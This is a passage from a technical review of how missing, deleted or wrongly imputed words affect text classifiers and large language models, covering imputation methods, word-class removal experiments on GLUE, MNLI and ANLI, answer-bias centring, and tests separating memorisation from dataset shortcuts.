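The spell-checker's results are the most relevant to choosing between visible gaps and wrong words. Its corrections made the noisy text worse on SNLI and in translation, and made little difference with RoBERTa on MRPC. In Sun and Jiang's example, typing errors turned "there is a fat duck swimming in the lake" into "there is a fat dack swimming in the leake". The spell-checker changed this to "there is a fat sack swimming in the leak", while the BERT method restored the original. "Duck" and "sack" are both one letter away from "dack", so spelling alone is not enough to choose between them. The SNLI network probably treats "dack"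 as an unknown word, much like a masked one, and "sack" as evidence about the scene.

### Diffusion models and large language models

Newer imputers can sample from many plausible fillings instead of always inserting the most likely one. Suppose "good" has a 40% probability in a certain kind of gap, and "bad" and "dull" have 30% each. An imputer that always chooses "good" restores 40% of the words, but it makes every such gap positive. One that draws words according to their probabilities restores only 34% (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), but it keeps the three words in their proper proportions. For training data, the second imputer may well be better despite its lower exact-match accuracy, because its errors don't all shift the text in the same direction.

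Diffusion language models, which are trained to repair damaged text, can draw samples in this way. Kholkin, Sokolov and colleagues (2026), in *Impute-EM*, trained one on text in which 20%, 30% or 50% of the characters were permanently missing. The model first learned from the surviving characters. It then filled the gaps, trained on the completed text, and repeated both steps five times. Its predictions got worse as more characters were missing, especially above 20%. Repeated filling and retraining recovered much of the loss relative to a model trained on clean text, mostly in the first few rounds.

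Kholkin and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the procedure, the model's predictions for the visible parts of the data eventually match the real data. This doesn't guarantee that what it fills in has the right distribution, because incomplete data can be compatible with several versions of the complete data, and nothing in the procedure selects the true one.

Their small text experiment used an alphabet of 27 characters, and a missing letter in "compe_ling" is far easier to guess than a missing word. They also measured only how well the model predicted text, not whether the filled text was useful for a classifier.

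The fillings closest to the true distribution can differ from those most useful for training other models. In their main experiments, on tables of numbers and categories, the researchers trained other models on the filled data, and their method ranked first on three of four datasets. On the fourth, its fillings came closest to the true distribution, but models did better when trained on fillings from three of the four rival methods. *On LLM-Enhanced Mixed-Type Data Imputation with High-Order Message Passing* (2025), which used a large language model to fill tables, found that more accurate imputation generally led to better classification. Both studies concern tables, so neither settles the question for sentences.

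Large language models that write from left to right may change the surviving words when they fill gaps by rewriting a whole text. *Finetuning LLMs for EvaCun 2025 token prediction shared task* (2025) describes training such models to restore missing words in ancient texts from tablets, with 15% of the words hidden. The researchers compared instructions to list all the missing words at once, supply them one at a time, or write out the whole document with the gaps filled. With the third method, the software has to force the model to reproduce the surviving words. Otherwise, any word in the output might be wrong, not just those filling the gaps.

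### Wrong fillings that read well

A mask or an obvious misspelling shows readers that the original word is missing. A good language model removes this warning even when its guess is wrong. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the original sentence was "'i want to draw you again,' he says". The network had to supply "draw", "again" and "says", and it produced "'i want to see you again,' he said". It restored one of the three words, close to its average. The result is good English, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the speaker was an artist.

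The errors also tend to make a text more ordinary. Another sentence in the same test describes "a house made of cheese". The word "cheese" was not missing, but if it had been, a model would more likely have written "wood" or "stone". Unexpected words are the hardest to restore, and they are often the reason someone wants to read the document.

None of these experiments tested whether human readers notice such errors, but in a scanned medical record, a plausible but wrong drug name could do more harm than a blank. The errors can also carry over into programs that process the text later. When Sun and Jiang passed the spell-checker's sentence to Google Translate, the Chinese translation described a fat sack swimming at a leak, and a reader of the translation would have had no misspelt word to explain it.

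With exact imputation, the program can record every word it filled in, as editors of ancient texts do when they print restored words in square brackets. It could also leave a gap masked whenever the model is unsure. In Pham and colleagues' tests, BERT's correct top guesses had an average probability of between 81% and 86%, so a probability threshold would keep many of them. It would exclude most of the wrong guesses only if the model is usually less confident when it makes a mistake.

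## Experiments that remove or replace words in test sentences

Developers often train a classifier on clean text and then use it on damaged text without repairing the text first. In 2022, Talman and colleagues tested this case on eight GLUE tasks. They also tested damaging only the training data and damaging both the training and test data. They used RoBERTa-base, which is similar in size to BERT-base but had more pretraining.

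The experiments deleted words by word class and left no placeholders. The eight classes were nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners (such as "the"), conjunctions and numerals. Combining these with eight tasks and three conditions gave 192 setups, all with the same training settings.

### Removing every noun

These scores without nouns are correlations multiplied by 100 for CoLA and STS-B, and accuracies for the other tasks. The last column gives the share of the above-chance score that remained when only the test sentences lacked nouns.

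| Task | Clean | Damaged training data | Damaged test data | Both damaged | Retention R, damaged test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64.1 | 39.7 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 28% |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 84% |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 86.3 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 84% |
| QQP | 91.3 | 86.7 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 55% |
| STS-B | 90.1 | 81.7 | 56.1 | 63.5 | 62% |
| MNLI | 87.9 | 85.6 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 72% |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 49% |
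| RTE | 70.0 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 19% |

The two RTE scores of 47.3 probably come from a failed training run. In the other seven tasks, removing nouns from the test sentences lowered scores more than removing them from the training data. By Liu and Ma's formula, the average share of the above-chance score that remained in these seven tasks was 88% with nouns removed from the training data, 60% with nouns removed from the test data and 74% with nouns removed from both.

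Part of the drop in scores occurs because the labels no longer match the damaged sentences. On STS-B, removing nouns would turn both "A man is playing a flute" and "A woman is playing a guitar" into "A is playing a". The human similarity rating still describes the original sentences, and no amount of training can recover the difference between them. Removing verbs does less harm on STS-B, with a score of 85.5, because the nouns still show whether the sentences describe the same scene.

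CoLA showed the opposite pattern. Removing verbs from the test sentences lowered the score to 4.3, close to guessing, presumably because few sentences labelled "grammatical" stay grammatical without their verbs. A model trained on sentences without verbs reached 20.2, presumably because it learned to judge whether the original sentence had been grammatical.

For most other tasks, removing verbs hurt performance less than removing nouns. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, scores fell 5 points without verbs and 22 without nouns. This makes sense because the names and things in a question are often the best guide to the sentence that answers it.

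### Why damage costs more at test time

A word hidden by random masking can still appear in other training examples, whereas removing all nouns from the training data leaves only the few that the tagger misses. Even so, removing nouns lowered MNLI accuracy by only 2.2 points.

After fine-tuning without nouns, the model could still use the nouns it had learned in pretraining. It scored 77.5 on test sentences without nouns and 85.6 on intact ones, a gain of 8 points from a class of words that was nearly absent from fine-tuning. On STS-B the gain was 18 points. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to compare two sentences, which it can learn from verbs and adjectives, and that the vectors from pretraining let it compare nouns in the same way.

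If a test sentence is missing the noun that decides its label, the model can only infer that noun from the other words in the sentence. Removing nouns from the test sentences lowered MNLI accuracy by 15.0 points, almost seven times the loss from damaged training data.

Some of this loss occurs because the model was never trained on sentences without nouns. Training on such sentences recovered 4.6 of the 15.0 points lost on MNLI, 11.0 of 21.6 on QNLI and 11.6 of 18.8 on QQP. On SST-2 it recovered only 1.5 of 7.3.

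A less favourable explanation for the recovery is that training on damaged text makes a model rely even more on shortcuts. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) interpreted the same pattern this way in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, where they found it with BERT on MNLI. A model that never sees nouns is likely to learn which of the remaining words tend to occur with each label. The three conditions cannot separate this effect from simple familiarity with damaged text, and both probably contribute.

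A training-time curve therefore doesn't show how well a classifier tolerates faulty inputs. Liu and Ma's classifiers kept 84% of their above-chance score with half of the training words masked, but a classifier trained on clean text may not keep 84% when half the words in its input are missing. On MNLI, removing nouns deletes only about a quarter of the words, and RoBERTa kept 96% of its above-chance score when the nouns were missing from the training data but 72% when they were missing from the test data.

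A developer who expects a certain kind of damage can add it to the training data. On MNLI, this would lower scores by 2 points on clean inputs and raise them by almost 5 on damaged ones, provided the damage in use is the same as in training.

### Small classes of words can matter a lot

The table shows how many percentage points BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% for each of the eight word classes in the 2021 study. The second column gives each class's share of all words and punctuation marks, calculated from the study's counts of deleted words.

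| Class removed | Share of the test text | Damaged training data | Damaged test data | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 25% | 3.0 | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| Verbs | 18% | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Determiners | 10% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Adjectives | 7% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Pronouns | 6% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Adverbs | 5% | 3.5 | 11.3 | 8.1 |
| Conjunctions | 3% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Numerals | 1% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

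Removing adverbs from the test sentences hurt performance almost as much as removing nouns, even though nouns are more than four times as common. The tag set counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, so removing adverbs also removes most of the negation and makes some labels wrong. Models can also use negation as a shortcut in MNLI, because the people who wrote the sentence pairs often used it to create contradictions.

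The reverse experiment supports this. With only nouns and verbs left in the test sentences, BERT's accuracy was 52.9%. Putting back the adverbs raised it to 62.6%, whereas putting back the pronouns, which are slightly more common, raised it to just 54.6%.

The missing ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to the likely harm, because it also matters which words are missing. A scanner that loses 5% of the words at random would leave most adverbs in place, but a program that removes "not" as an unimportant word could do as much harm as one that deletes a fifth of the text.

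The 2021 study also trained BERT on the original MNLI data together with eight damaged copies, each lacking one word class. Accuracy on intact sentences rose from 83.7% to 84.1%, and from 83.8% to 84.3% on kinds of writing absent from the training data. Gains this small could be due to chance, but the damaged copies did no visible harm. The study did not test this model on damaged sentences, where the extra copies would presumably have helped more.

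### Clues that survive the removal

RoBERTa did best without nouns on SST-2 and MRPC, so Talman and colleagues looked for clues that remained in those sentences.

In film reviews, many of the words that express an opinion are not nouns. Without its nouns, the review "It proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study" became "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding". Another review became "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is still easy to recognise as negative.

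The researchers counted such cases with NRCLex, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. RoBERTa labelled 761 reviews without nouns correctly, and the program found the right sentiment in 383 of them. When the researchers also removed the adjectives, RoBERTa still got 672 right, which is 77% of the test set, but the program found the right sentiment in only 125.

Some of the remaining 547 correct answers would be lucky guesses, since a model that only guessed would get half the reviews right. To get others right, RoBERTa can use verbs and adverbs that aren't on the list, and phrases whose words are neutral on their own. The count would be better evidence if the researchers had also reported how often the program found the opposite sentiment.

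Among the MRPC sentence pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly without nouns, 76% still contained a lexical paraphrase, meaning a pair of words with similar meanings. For example, in one pair of news sentences about a computer virus, the FBI is "seeking" information in the first and trying "to locate" a person in the second. Both verbs remain after the nouns are removed and suggest that the sentences report the same event.

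That figure has no counterpart for the pairs that RoBERTa got wrong. Similar words might be nearly as common in those pairs, because MRPC's non-paraphrases also share a lot of vocabulary. For example, one pair about a musician is labeled "not a paraphrase", but both sentences still contain "he had a deep" and "Brazilian" after the nouns are removed.

MRPC's unbalanced labels also make the result look better than it is. A model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 68%, and RoBERTa kept about 69% of its advantage over that baseline without nouns, not 84%. RoBERTa may have kept some of that advantage by guessing the missing words, although it guesses less well once the other nouns are gone.

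### The 2026 reproduction

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the noun experiments as the first step of a study of large language models. They trained each model three times and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of a single unusual run.

New tests reproduced most of the published results. RoBERTa's new MNLI scores were 87.8 for clean text, 85.8 for damaged training data, 72.8 for damaged test data and 77.7 for both, all within 0.3 points of the published scores. BERT's MNLI scores were within 0.6 points. On CoLA, the clean score was 5 points lower than before, but the score still dropped sharply when nouns were removed.

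RTE was the important exception. The published score was 47.3 whether the damage was in the training data alone or in both sets. In RTE's development set, 131 of the 277 pairs (47.3%) are labeled "entailment", so the original model had evidently learned to give that answer every time. None of the three runs in the reproduction failed this way, and they averaged 62.9 with damage in the training data alone and 56.7 with damage in both sets.

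This correction changes one of the 2022 conclusions. Damaged training data had appeared to lower the RTE score by 23 points, one of the two largest drops along with CoLA's, but the corrected drop is about 8 points. RTE now follows the same order as the other tasks, since damaging only the test data gave a score of 54.0%, barely above the 52.7% that a model would get by always answering "not entailment".

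An odd result on MRPC also disappeared in the reproduction. In 2022, training on sentences without nouns had seemed to make RoBERTa slightly worse at labelling such sentences, as it scored 80.2 with this training and 82.4 without it. In the reproduction, it scored 82.3 with the training and 79.6 without it, so the training helped, as it did elsewhere.

The researchers then removed nouns from the test sentences given to four encoders trained on clean text. Besides RoBERTa and BERT, they tested ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Each cell gives the score before and after removing the nouns.

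| Encoder | CoLA | MRPC | RTE | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 58.8 → 15.3 | 88.1 → 79.6 | 70.8 → 54.0 | 89.9 → 55.8 |
| BERT | 56.4 → 16.2 | 81.9 → 77.8 | 64.0 → 53.5 | 88.4 → 56.6 |
| ModernBERT | 58.9 → 13.7 | 84.1 → 78.9 | 58.7 → 48.9 | 89.2 → 53.1 |
| XLM-R | 43.5 → 19.2 | 84.2 → 77.9 | 59.2 → 51.1 | 86.3 → 50.9 |

The four encoders behaved similarly. On STS-B, all of them kept between 59% and 64% of their clean score. ModernBERT's newer design did not make it more tolerant, and it lost 20 points on MRPC when the words were shuffled, more than any other encoder. ModernBERT and XLM-R scored so low on clean RTE text that their losses there mean little. The effect of removing nouns seems to depend mostly on the task rather than the encoder.

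(The paper names F1 as its metric for MRPC, but the scores look like accuracies. When the encoders received only one sentence of each pair, they all scored about 31.6, which is the share of non-paraphrases. A model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would get this accuracy, while its F1 would be zero.)

### Changing one word at a time

Removing a whole word class is severe and unusual damage. Moradi and Samwald (2021) made much smaller changes in an earlier study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on clean text. XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders. They also used ELMo, an older network that builds its word vectors from letters. They then deleted one random word, repeated one, or replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary database. Synonyms are closer to good imputation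 than to random replacement.

The table shows the average number of points the four models lost with at most one change per text.

| Task | Deletion | Repetition | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 15.0 | 3.0 | 18.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 18.0 | 5.0 | 19.5 |
| Finding names in news | 10.9 | 9.0 | 19.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 10.2 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Choosing the answer to a question | 13.6 | 3.9 | 15.9 |

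Repeating words did the least harm, as one would expect, because it adds no false information and removes nothing. The models differed most when synonyms replaced words. In classifying question types, BERT lost 25 points, RoBERTa 20 and ELMo 10. Moradi and Samwald suggest that RoBERTa and XLNet handled synonyms better than BERT because they were pretrained on more text, but this doesn't explain why ELMo, the weakest model on clean text, lost the least.

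These losses are hard to believe because other experiments found much smaller ones. On film reviews, RoBERTa lost 19.5 points when a single word was missing. In the later GLUE experiments, a smaller RoBERTa lost only 7.3 points when every noun was missing, and Pham and colleagues' classifiers lost 3.5 points when one word was deleted.

Some details of the method may have contributed to the difference. For deletion and synonyms, three annotators checked the damaged texts by hand, corrected labels that no longer fitted and discarded texts that made no sense, until they had 200 for each dataset. Moradi and Samwald compared the score on these 200 texts with the score on the full clean test set, rather than on the same 200 texts before the damage. With so few texts, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too small to explain the difference. Discarding senseless texts should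 have made the test easier.

Averaged over all seven kinds of word-level change, RoBERTa lost 11.5 points on film reviews with one change per text and 14.8 with up to four. The later changes added only about one point each, which is strangely little if each change does harm of its own. Something common to all the altered texts, such as the way the program split and rejoined the words, may have lowered the scores. A control test on texts that went through the same program with no words changed would settle this.

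The film-review results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the data. The paper describes five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", but reports accuracies of 92% to 94% for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on clean text. Models of that generation reached such scores with two labels, but with five they usually classified little more than half of the reviews correctly.

The study is most useful as an early warning that small changes to a test sentence can matter, but its scores are a poor basis for estimating how much accuracy falls when one word is missing.

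### When people cannot label the damaged text

The word-class experiments score a model's answer against the label of the original sentence. If a person could no longer work out that label from the altered sentence, a correct answer may mean that the model made good use of the remaining evidence, or that it used a shortcut unrelated to the meaning.

The 2021 study argues that sentences without nouns "make very little sense to humans" and gives examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also describe many items from the earlier tests as difficult or impossible for people to label. Two other studies quantify similar claims.

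Moradi and Samwald showed 20 participants texts with a deleted word, a word replaced by a synonym, an added or removed negation, or a changed word order, each next to its original. The participants judged that 39% of the changed texts still made sense and matched their label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense. Adding or removing a negation is meant to change the meaning, so these edits probably account for many of the changed labels.

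In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tried to destroy the meaning of sentences completely, using nine methods such as shuffling the words, sorting them alphabetically and deleting the half of them that mattered least to the model's answer. Crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences and 86% of those with deletions to be incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the intact ones.

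Crowd workers also tried to label 450 damaged entailment pairs. They labeled 35% correctly, about what guessing among three labels would achieve, compared with 77% of intact pairs.

RoBERTa-base behaved very differently. The table shows how often its prediction stayed the same after the damage. In tasks with two sentences, only one was damaged.

| Task | Words shuffled | Half of the words deleted | Half replaced by random words | Random guessing |
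|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79% | 69% | 63% | 33% |
| SNLI | 81% | 73% | 52% | 33% |
| QQP | 88% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| MRPC | 80% | 77% | 57% | 50% |
| SST-2 | 85% | 83% | 78% | 50% |

In one example, the hypothesis read "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the" after its words were sorted alphabetically, and RoBERTa still gave "entailment" a probability of 97%. Word order mattered only slightly more in training. Models that Gupta and colleagues trained only on shuffled sentences reached about 97% of the normal accuracy on intact MNLI pairs, and 92% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 94% after normal training.

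**Missing words and wrong words at test time.** The middle columns give a rare direct comparison of deleting words and replacing the same words with random ones. Random replacement changed more predictions than deletion in all five tasks. On the paraphrase tasks, though, many of these changes may be correct, because a question no longer means the same as its pair if half its words are random.

SST-2 is a fairer test because random words rarely change whether a review is favourable. On SST-2, deleting words changed 17.5% of the predictions and replacing them with random words changed 21.9%, or 1.25 times as many. This agrees with the modest penalty for wrong words in Liu and Ma's training experiments. The ratio applies only to the less important half of the words and might be different for words like "compelling".

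The 2021 study lists sentence pairs that BERT labelled correctly with the nouns removed, and some of these pairs make more sense than others. One has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". A careful reader would also answer "contradiction", because "not all" conflicts with "every single", so the remaining words support BERT's answer in this case.

In another pair, the hypothesis is "and Japanese have no between them". In the premise, two groups "are joined by" something, so a reader might guess contradiction. A model could give the same answer just because "no" often appears in MNLI's contradictions. A third pair consists of "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving", with the label "entailment". Nothing in these words supports that label, so BERT's correct answer must have come from chance or from a pattern in the dataset.

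Luck accounts for a fair number of such cases. BERT classified 69.8% of the pairs without nouns correctly. If it classified some pairs reliably and picked evenly among the three labels for the rest, it classified about 55% reliably and got another 15% right by chance. More than a fifth of its correct answers would then be luck, so some are bound to look inexplicable.

In the other cases, the model's robustness is useful only if the clue it relies on would still work on new text. "Awful" signals a bad review because of what the word means, so a model that relies on it when nouns are missing should also work on next year's reviews. "No" signals a contradiction in MNLI largely because of how the dataset's writers wrote their examples, so a model that relies on it is likely to fail on text from other sources.

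The 2021 study tested this with ANLI, a dataset of entailment pairs that annotators wrote to fool a strong model, which leaves fewer shortcuts. ANLI has three parts of increasing difficulty. In the first, RoBERTa-large got 73.8% right on intact pairs, 43.7% without nouns and 35.5% with shuffled words, against a chance level of 33%. In the other two parts, accuracy without nouns was 36.0% and 32.4%. Much of the apparent tolerance on MNLI therefore seems to come from the dataset. But ANLI also has longer premises and lower scores on intact pairs, so shortcuts may not be the only difference.

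Researchers therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of result. Moradi and Samwald treat a falling score as a weakness of the model. Gupta and colleagues hold that a reliable model should fall to the level of guessing on senseless text, and the 2021 study treats a large fall as evidence of a good dataset. Both views are reasonable for the sentences these researchers have in mind. A model should keep its answer when the remaining words still determine the label and become unsure when they don't. To test this, researchers would need to have people label each damaged sentence, then score the model separately on the sentences people could label and those they could not.

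If a classifier remains confident when its input is senseless, its users get no warning. RoBERTa's average confidence on MNLI was 98% for intact sentence pairs and 95% for senseless ones. On SST-2, it was above 99% for both intact and senseless inputs.

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect senseless input by adding "invalid" as an extra label and training on damaged examples as well as intact ones. The model labelled 97% of the senseless MNLI pairs "invalid", while its accuracy on intact pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. On SST-2, it labelled 96% of the senseless examples "invalid", and its accuracy on intact examples fell from 94.0% to 92.8%.

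Training a classifier to reject incomprehensible text is useful where a wrong label has serious consequences and a person can check the rejected texts. It could do more harm than good where a rough answer is better than none. For example, a film review that has lost half its words may be incomprehensible but still contain "awful", and rejecting it would discard a correct negative label.

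## The same word-removal tests on large language models

A large language model can label texts without fine-tuning. The user describes the task in a prompt, and the model writes the label. Unlike a fine-tuned RoBERTa, it has not adapted its weights to one dataset, but its training data may include the dataset used in the test. If it still labels a sentence pair correctly after the nouns are removed, it may have memorized the original pair, or it may be using a shortcut that still works without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reproduced the older encoder results as a baseline for distinguishing these explanations.

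The researchers tested eight language models. They ran four on their own hardware: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights. They used the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a cloud service. For the entailment tasks, the prompt contained both sentences and asked the model to answer with one word, either "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". For the first four models, the researchers took the most probable of these words as the answer, so they always got a label, even when the input made no sense.

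The study used 19 kinds of damage. Nine remove word classes, five keep only certain classes, three shuffle the words, and one of the other two removes the premise altogether. The study tested the cloud models on about half of these. It tested Grok 4.7, which can't run without reasoning first, on five, using 400 items per task.

### Missing nouns on MNLI and ANLI

Because the models differ in how well they do on intact text, the study compares them by retention:

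R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_damaged and s_clean are the accuracies on damaged and intact text, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. R is 100 when accuracy doesn't drop and 0 when it falls to chance.

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 90.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 73.3% with the nouns removed. Chance accuracy (c) is 33.3% with three labels, so R, the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remains, is 100 × 40.0 / 57.5, or 70. In the first round of ANLI, which leaves fewer shortcuts, removing nouns lowered the model's accuracy from 74.0% to 42.5%, so R is 100 × 9.2 / 40.7, or 23.

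The table gives R for all the models, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
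| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

Without nouns, every model that answers directly keeps between 36% and 72% of its above-chance score on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI pairs. Yet they kept nearly the same share of their above-chance scores on MNLI (70% and 68%) and similar shares on ANLI (19% and 14%). The ANLI figures are less precise for weak models. OLMo 3 7B scored only 18 points above chance on intact pairs, so a one-point change in accuracy changes the share it keeps by more than five percentage points.

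The contrast is much smaller for verbs, and for some classes it disappears or reverses. These are the ranges of R for the four models that the researchers ran themselves:

| Damage | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| No nouns | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| No verbs | 66–79 | 49–60 |
| No adjectives | 77–82 | 64–72 |
| No adverbs | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| No numerals | 96–98 | 65–71 |
| No determiners | 91–93 | 91–93 |
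| Words shuffled | 32–52 | 2–18 |
| Only nouns and verbs left | 30–38 | 8–23 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adverbs left | 49–59 | 9–28 |

ANLI is more sensitive than MNLI to the loss of some kinds of words and less sensitive to the loss of others. Removing numerals hardly affects the score on MNLI but lowers it by about 30% on ANLI, presumably because many ANLI hypotheses depend on a date or a quantity in a Wikipedia passage. Adverbs, which include "not" and "never", matter more on MNLI. Restoring them to a text reduced to nouns and verbs raises R by 19 to 24 points on MNLI and by at most 5 on ANLI. BERT showed a similar jump on MNLI.

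Grok 4.7 is the exception to the main contrast, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. The MNLI test had only 400 items, so sampling error alone could move the 43% by more than ten points. Mistral Large 3, which doesn't reason before answering, has the next smallest contrast. Answer probabilities were unavailable only for these two language models. For the others, the researchers used the probabilities to correct a bias in the answers, which generally helped more on MNLI than on ANLI. Grok's result may therefore be partly due to the lack of this correction, as well as to its reasoning.

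Putting damaged examples in the prompt did not help. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% on MNLI without examples and 72% with five, whether or not the examples had nouns. Fine-tuning on text without nouns had helped RoBERTa, but that used all of MNLI's training pairs.

### Answer bias and how centring corrects it

Removing words also pushes a language model towards giving the same answer every time. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave one label to 96% of the MNLI pairs, and its accuracy fell to about 35%, barely above guessing. It may still be able to tell the pairs apart, assigning "entailment" a higher probability for true entailments than for other pairs, but assigning "neutral" an even higher probability for nearly every pair.

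Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by centring the scores. For each kind of damage, they average the score of each answer over all the items and subtract that average before picking the highest. Here is an example with invented scores, which are logarithms of probabilities:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all damaged pairs | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
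| One particular pair | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| The same pair after centring | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The uncorrected answer is "neutral", as it is for most pairs. But "entailment" scores much better for this pair than it usually does, so the centred answer is "entailment". Centring does not use the correct labels, but it assumes that they are about equally common, as they are in MNLI. If nine in ten pairs were neutral, centring would remove a justified preference for "neutral".

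The next table shows how much the correction changes the results on MNLI with nouns removed. The study gives the raw figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the other raw figures were calculated from its published accuracies.

| Model | Share of the most common answer, intact → no nouns | R from raw accuracy | R after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 38% → 44% | 65 | 70 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35% → 47% | 64 | 68 |
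| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% → 57% | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 38% → 65% | 41 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 87% | 22 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 63% → 96% | 6 | 47 |

By raw accuracy, the best model loses almost no balance and keeps two thirds of its score, while the worst collapses almost completely. After centring, which subtracts a constant to correct for bias, even the worst model keeps almost half its score. The order of the models hardly changes, so the most biased models also seem to lose the most information. Alternatively, their bias may vary from pair to pair, which subtracting a constant can't fix.

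Mistral Large 3's 36%, the lowest figure in the main contrast, is raw and would probably rise with centring. RoBERTa's 72% is also raw, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in comparisons with the corrected language models.

The centred figure estimates how much useful information a model still gets from the damaged text. A user who takes the model's uncentred answers gets the raw accuracy, which would be about 42% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer could centre the scores of a working system, but would need access to the probabilities, a batch of inputs with similar damage and a rough idea of how common each label is.

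### Memorisation or shortcuts

MNLI dates from 2018 or earlier and is widely available online, so memorisation is an obvious explanation for its high retention. If memorisation is the cause, retention should be higher for items in the models' training data than for other items. If shortcuts are the cause, retention should be higher for items that have shortcuts, and this advantage should disappear when the damage removes the shortcuts.

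**Signs of exposure.** Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of prior exposure to the benchmarks in three ways. First, they hid one content word per item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. In the sentence-pair tasks, it restored the exact word in 43% to 70% of cases, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence rather than by recalling the item. For words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate was 29% on MNLI and between 27% and 34% on the rounds of ANLI.

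On film reviews, this much newer model restored 14% of the hidden content words, while BERT had restored 49% of hidden words of all kinds in a similar test. The tests used different prompts and reviews, but much of the gap must come from leaving out function words, which are easy to restore.

The second check measured the probability a model assigns to the rarest tokens in a text, which should be higher if the model saw the text in training. OLMo 3 32B assigned these tokens the highest probabilities in the first two rounds of ANLI, but Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern. The third check was a search of the public training data for OLMo's previous version, looking for exact runs of 13 words. The search matched 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, because ANLI takes its premises from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

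The OLMo data contain more of ANLI's text than of MNLI's, yet the models cope much worse with damage to ANLI. Exposure made no clear difference within each dataset either. Of 80 comparisons between items whose premises were found in the training data and items whose premises were not found, 7 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, with differences in both directions. Chance alone would produce about 4. The search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, and finding a premise does not show that its hypothesis and label appeared with it. Too few hypotheses were found to test them separately.

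**Items that need no premise.** To find the items with shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the hypotheses alone. It labelled 54% of the MNLI pairs correctly without seeing a premise, against 42% to 43% in ANLI. They called the pairs it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". On MNLI, the easy pairs suffered less from most kinds of damage:

- Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones, OLMo 3 7B lost 4.0 points less, and Qwen3.8-27B lost 2.0 points less.
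- With the words shuffled, the two OLMo models lost 10.2 and 6.7 points less on easy pairs.
- With only nouns and verbs left, the three models lost between 2.3 and 4.4 points *more* on easy pairs. This damage removes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues to a contradiction.

The reversal is hard to explain by memorisation. But only these three models show the whole pattern. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs without nouns, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. The simple classifier must also miss some shortcuts, so the "hard" group probably contains pairs that a model can solve from the hypothesis alone.

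RTE, an old GLUE task, is a further check. It is at least as likely as MNLI to have leaked into training data, but the same type of classifier did no better than chance when given only the RTE hypotheses. With nouns removed, every model in the study, including RoBERTa, kept less of its score on RTE than on MNLI.

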